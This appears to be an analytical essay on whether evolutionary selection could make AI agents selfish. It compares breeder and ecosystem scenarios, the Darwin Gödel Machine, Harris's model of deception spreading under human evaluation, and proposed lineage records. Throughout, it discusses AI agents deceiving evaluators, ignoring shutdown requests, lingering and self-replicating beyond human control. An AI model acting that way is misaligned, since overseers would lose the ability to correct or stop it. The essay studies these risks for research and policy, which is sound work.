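Hendrycks argued that AI agents will meet Lewontin's conditions and that selection will therefore tend to make them selfish. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet the conditions but deny that selfishness follows.

Godfrey-Smith's idea of *Darwinian spaces* treats natural selection as a matter of degree. It places each population on several scales, such as how faithfully its members are copied and how much their success depends on their own characteristics rather than luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they copy themselves but don't vary. AI development also differs from the standard cases because developers borrow improvements from unrelated systems and sometimes redesign a system from scratch.

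Boudry and Friederich argue that the most important difference between AI development and evolution in the wild is that intelligent people do the selecting. Lewontin's conditions apply regardless of who or what selects, so dog breeding meets them too. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using this broad definition to show that selection applies to AI, then drawing a conclusion that holds only for blind selection. They agree with him that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology, but say it is crucial for predicting which traits will evolve.

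An animal is usually considered domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most of them choose their own mates. Many dog breeds have become obedient because people killed dogs that attacked humans, or didn't breed from them. But people bred other dogs to fight, so domesticated doesn't mean safe. An army could likewise breed lethal AI systems. AI is still domesticated by this standard, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself and competing in the wild. Developers also try to weed out systems that seem selfish or deceitful, which should put those traits at a disadvantage.

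This is a good reply to the claim that selection makes AI selfish by default, but it doesn't rule out selection for agents that keep running. The company that copies its surviving agents controls their reproduction completely, so those agents count as domesticated, even though the company never chose to breed for survival. Darwin called something similar *unconscious selection*, in which breeders change a breed without meaning to. Boudry and Friederich mention it as a step between deliberate breeding and natural selection.

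They consider whether market competition could breed selfish AI by accident. Their main counterexamples are aviation and nuclear power, which became safer despite commercial pressure. Airlines that neglect safety lose customers, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt Pan Am. But plane crashes are widely publicized, whereas an agent that runs for an extra month may cost its owner only a few dollars and damage nobody's reputation.

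AI also differs from planes and reactors in that its designers often can't explain how it works. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders managed for centuries without knowing about DNA, although crops such as potatoes sometimes turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. In their view, selection without knowledge of the mechanism is riskier but not blind.

Another objection is that a clever AI could work out which traits its selectors want and pretend to have those traits. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI with a motive to pretend must already be selfish, so this can't explain how selfishness evolves. They add that deception would count as Darwinian only if it built up over many generations without the designers countering it, and they know of no good reason to expect that. Their first point works against deliberate scheming, but the digital organisms in Avida evolved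 to hide their copying speed without any motive. Avida does support their second point, because Ofria noticed the problem and eventually fixed it.

Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems could become selfish and dangerous if they "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for resources. They don't rule out that human error or a reckless experiment could lead to this. Even then, they add, intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection.

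### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In April 2026, Müller and colleagues drew a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS. They distinguish *breeder scenarios*, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from *ecosystem scenarios*, in which selection arises from an open environment that nobody directs. They give Tierra as an example of an ecosystem scenario.

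Boudry responded at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and describes his later commentary in PNAS as a condensed version of that essay. Müller and colleagues published their reply on 2 July. The two sides agree that blind evolution of AI would be dangerous, but disagree about how close it is and whether breeding of AI by humans is much safer.

Müller and colleagues say that the domestication argument assumes central control. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model or an agent template, so thousands of users, hobbyists and competitors affect which versions spread. They think this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry replies that domestication was never centralised either. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped crops and dogs, often without thinking about it, and their different tastes produced many breeds. He expects selection by people with varied preferences to make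 AI less likely to converge on one selfish type.

Variety among the people choosing agents helps prevent this selection only if they want conflicting things and don't share agents. Suppose ten companies run fleets of equal and constant size, and one accidentally selects for agents that linger. If the companies share nothing, those agents can't exceed a tenth of the total. But if the other nine download agents from a public library that ranks them by time since their last crash, lingering agents could spread to all ten fleets. Companies that want different things from their agents might also use the same faulty clean-up script, which could leave lingering agents running in every fleet.

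Müller and colleagues add that even if AI companies select for docility, later users may select for engagement or for evading filters. Boudry answers that this is still breeding by people who want those traits, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. That may settle who is to blame, but it doesn't affect the agents' growth rates, because people rarely delete an agent they find addictive, whether or not anyone intended it to be.

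Müller and colleagues argue that selecting AI systems for cognitive ability narrows the gap in ability that lets humans control them, whereas farmers selected animals for traits such as fur colour or milk flavour, which don't make an animal harder to control. Boudry disagrees, pointing to chess programs, which became far better than any human at chess without becoming harder to control.

Chess programs are a weak test, since they can't rent servers or edit their own instructions. The shutdown tests on coding agents described earlier are more relevant and offer Boudry some support. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 ignored far fewer requests than the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B, so resistance didn't rise with ability, at least in that comparison. The two models may have ignored fewer requests because their developers trained them to comply, which would be domestication working as intended. But these results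 don't show that people could still control an agent that was trying to avoid them.

In their July reply, Müller and colleagues argue that breeding can go wrong because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If an agent fails disastrously once in 10,000 runs, a company that tests it 1,000 times has a 90% chance of seeing no such failure. It would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

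An agent that resists only one in 10,000 attempts to delete it survives hardly any longer as a result, so resistance gives it almost no selective advantage, even though a single failure can be catastrophic. A disposition that appears rarely in tests but often in use is more likely to spread.

Boudry thinks deception currently reduces an AI system's chances of survival, because developers retrain models that deceive and select against the behaviour in later releases. But developers can respond only to deception they notice, so their checks also favour deception that is harder to detect. Which effect is stronger depends on how much the undetected deception helps a model.

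### How much caution does the evidence justify?

Boudry says his opponents overstate how close the danger is. Müller and colleagues reply that companies disclose too little for anyone to be confident about timing. They cite the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

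Their own standard is stricter, because they say the only acceptable response is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. The Rio wording easily justifies requiring companies to record which agents they copy, because this is fairly cheap. It doesn't by itself justify expensive measures such as banning open-weight releases, and someone who wanted those would have to show that the benefits were worth the cost.

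Müller and colleagues treat the Fudan and Palisade experiments as a sign that the threat is near. Agents that can copy themselves could escape human control, which an ecosystem scenario requires. In most of these tests, however, the researchers had told the agents to make copies.

Müller and colleagues also warned of a "Wuhan moment" for AI. Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for millions of years, whereas people have bred AI throughout its history. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that experts knew before the pandemic how new animal diseases could reach people, and that stricter rules could have restricted those routes.

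The two sides are closer on policy than their language suggests. Müller and colleagues want AI reproduction to stay under centralised human control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Boudry thinks AI systems will probably go feral at some point, by accident or through malice, and says self-replicating agents in the wild should probably be banned.

### Who sets the test in the Darwin Gödel Machine?

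The sharpest disagreement over a real system concerns the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 research project in which coding agents modify their own code. The system picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to produce a new version, and tests that version on coding tasks. Versions that do well can be used to produce further versions. Because the agents improve themselves by writing code, an agent that codes better may also be better at improving itself.

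Müller and colleagues think techniques like this are moving closer to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry disagrees because the researchers chose the tests, which involve fixing software bugs (SWE-bench) and solving programming exercises (Polyglot). The agents' scores largely determine which of them have offspring, and none of them copies itself outside the experiment. Boudry is right that this is breeding, because people still control the selection even though the agents control part of the variation.

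But setting the test doesn't give people full control over what evolves. A coding test without shutdown requests does not select against agents that ignore them. If the best coder in the archive also ignored such requests, its offspring could inherit both traits, and ignoring shutdown requests would spread only because it came with coding skill. Nobody appears to have reported this in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but adding shutdown requests to the tests would be a simple way to check for it and select against it.

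A test can also reward the wrong behaviour. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* models agents that generate several variants of themselves and keep the one that scores best. If the scoring rule is wrong, generating more variants leads the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their scores keep improving. In this model, natural selection based on real results can eventually correct the population, though perhaps slowly. In a company's fleet, that correction would require real performance, not just test scores, to affect which agents people copy.

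### Harris's model of AIs that design their successors

Kenneth Harris of University College London studies this division of control in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, published in April 2026. In his model, AI programs design their successors, and a program's fitness is the amount of computing power that humans decide to give its successors.

The possible programs form an endlessly branching tree in which no branch returns to an earlier program. Each program has fixed probabilities of designing each of its possible successors. The population grows each generation by a factor equal to its average fitness.

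What matters in the long run is a program's *lineage exponent*, the average factor by which its line of descendants grows per generation. If Z(s) is the size of the line after s generations, starting from 1, then the lineage exponent g is the value that

Z(s)^(1/s)

approaches as s increases, when it settles on one. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's line is three times as large as B's. After three, B's line is ahead by 4 to 3, and after ten by 512 to 3. The exponents are 1 for A and 2 for B. Evaluators who looked only at the first generation would expect the wrong line to win.

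Fitness need not rise in this model, even though humans reward it. People can choose only among the designs that the AIs produce, so if every program designs only one successor, and each successor is slightly less fit than its designer, average fitness falls no matter how people divide the computing power.

Harris shows that a condition he calls *η-locking* prevents this decline. Every program must have at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which produces only exact copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness approaches the highest fitness of any reachable program.

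For example, suppose the highest fitness is 2 and η is 10%. A locked copy of a program with that fitness doubles every generation. The unlocked programs lose at least a tenth of their offspring to locked lines, so they grow by a factor of at most 1.8. After 50 generations, the ratio of the locked line to the unlocked programs has risen by a factor of at least 190. Locked lines eventually make up nearly the whole population. A company could create this condition by always keeping some exact copies of earlier agents, but if a successful agent was hard to stop, the company would preserve that trait too.

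A weaker condition, *η-preservation*, requires only a fixed chance that a successor is at least as fit as its parent. It guarantees a minimum long-run average fitness, but fitness can still dip repeatedly.

### Why breeding can select for deception

Harris then supposes that humans misjudge the AIs, so a program's fitness is its real capability plus its ability to deceive evaluators. If locking holds and fitness has an upper limit, both approach their highest reachable values. A program with only one of them scores lower than a program with both.

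Selection can spread deception quickly even when people decide how much computing power each type of AI gets and nobody wants deceptive AI. If two types are equally capable, with a fitness of 10, and one gains 3 more by deceiving evaluators, the ratio of the deceptive type to the other grows by a factor of 1.3 each generation. Starting from one in a million, the deceptive type would reach half the population after about 53 generations.

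The model therefore describes how deception could build up gradually when humans do the breeding, which Boudry and Friederich said nobody had given a good reason to expect. However, it assumes that evaluators never change how they score, whereas Boudry and Friederich expect developers to notice the problem and respond. Whether they are right depends on whether evaluators improve faster than the deception does, which can't be determined from the model.

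Harris tentatively suggests basing reproduction on objective, automated tests instead of human judgement. That would remove the reward for fooling people, but AIs could still evolve to exploit flaws in the tests. High average fitness also doesn't guarantee safety, because a population in which almost every program is excellent may still be too dangerous if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe.

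The model makes several strong assumptions:

- Humans keep full control of computing power, and a program's fitness doesn't depend on which other programs are running.
- AIs don't communicate, cooperate, combine their code or respond to what people do.
- In the deception result, capability and deception evolve independently, so a deceptive AI is no better or worse at designing capable successors.
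- Lines grow smoothly, so a rare type never dies out by bad luck, though most rare lineages of real agents would.

Each program in the model also exists for only one generation and continues only through copies, so the model can't represent an agent that simply runs for longer than the others. Self-preservation could matter only by attracting more computing power for successors. For example, if evaluators gave agents credit for running for long periods without interruption, self-preservation would spread in the same way as deception.

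### What operators would have to record

Rana and Singh responded to *Evolvable AI* in PNAS on 10 July 2026. They find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but hard to apply in regulation without measurable thresholds. Existing rules are mostly based on what a model can do and how people intend to use it, and they want assessors to also ask whether a system can "become a lineage".

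Continual Harness is a method that lets an agent rewrite its prompt, skills and memory during a single continuous run. On its own, this is one agent changing over its lifetime, but it could become part of an evolutionary process if people copied the agent's final state.

Rana and Singh would make release depend on several conditions. Agents could not obtain cloud computers on their own or deploy themselves without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its operator could revoke. Agents would run in isolated environments, and an independent party would log their riskier actions. They would also have to pass shutdown tests, both in situations they were trained on and in unfamiliar ones.

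These are mostly pass-or-fail rules, and Rana and Singh give no numerical limits. The rules would make it harder for agents to escape but wouldn't stop a company from breeding long-lasting agents itself. Operators could detect that only if the lineage records that Rana and Singh propose also included how long agents last and why they stop.

| Record | Details | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Launches | When each agent started, and which person or program started it | How fast each type is copied, and on whose decision |
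| Parentage | The design, memory and files it began with, and any it later took from other agents | Whether new agents inherit the disposition |
| Lifetimes | When it stopped, or that it is still running | How fast each type is deleted |
| Deletions | Who or what stopped it, and why | Where any advantage comes from |

The right fix depends on which deletion process favors lingering agents. Suppose a company's clean-up job stops ordinary agents at a rate of 0.60 a week and lingering ones at 0.10, while staff stop both at 0.10. The lingering agents' whole advantage comes from the clean-up job, so the company should repair that job instead of asking staff to delete more agents at random.

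A large advantage is quick to detect. Observing lingering agents for 20 agent-weeks (for example, 20 agents for one week) would be enough to distinguish a deletion rate of 0.20 from one of 0.70. Distinguishing 0.65 from 0.70, as in the slow case, would take more than 1,000 agent-weeks, but the company would also have longer to respond.

Operators could use these records even without a good test for the disposition. They could compare the growth rates of different lineages and examine the fastest-growing ones. With thousands of lineages, some will grow fast by luck, so operators should check whether the same ones still lead in a later period. A lineage may also grow fast just because customers like its agents best, so operators would have to test whether those agents stop when told to.

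A company could use the same records to measure the difference between breeder and ecosystem scenarios. It could report what fraction of its new agents were started by a person or an approved program, and what fraction were started by other agents without approval. But it couldn't count the copies that matter most in an ecosystem scenario, which are those on machines it doesn't control.
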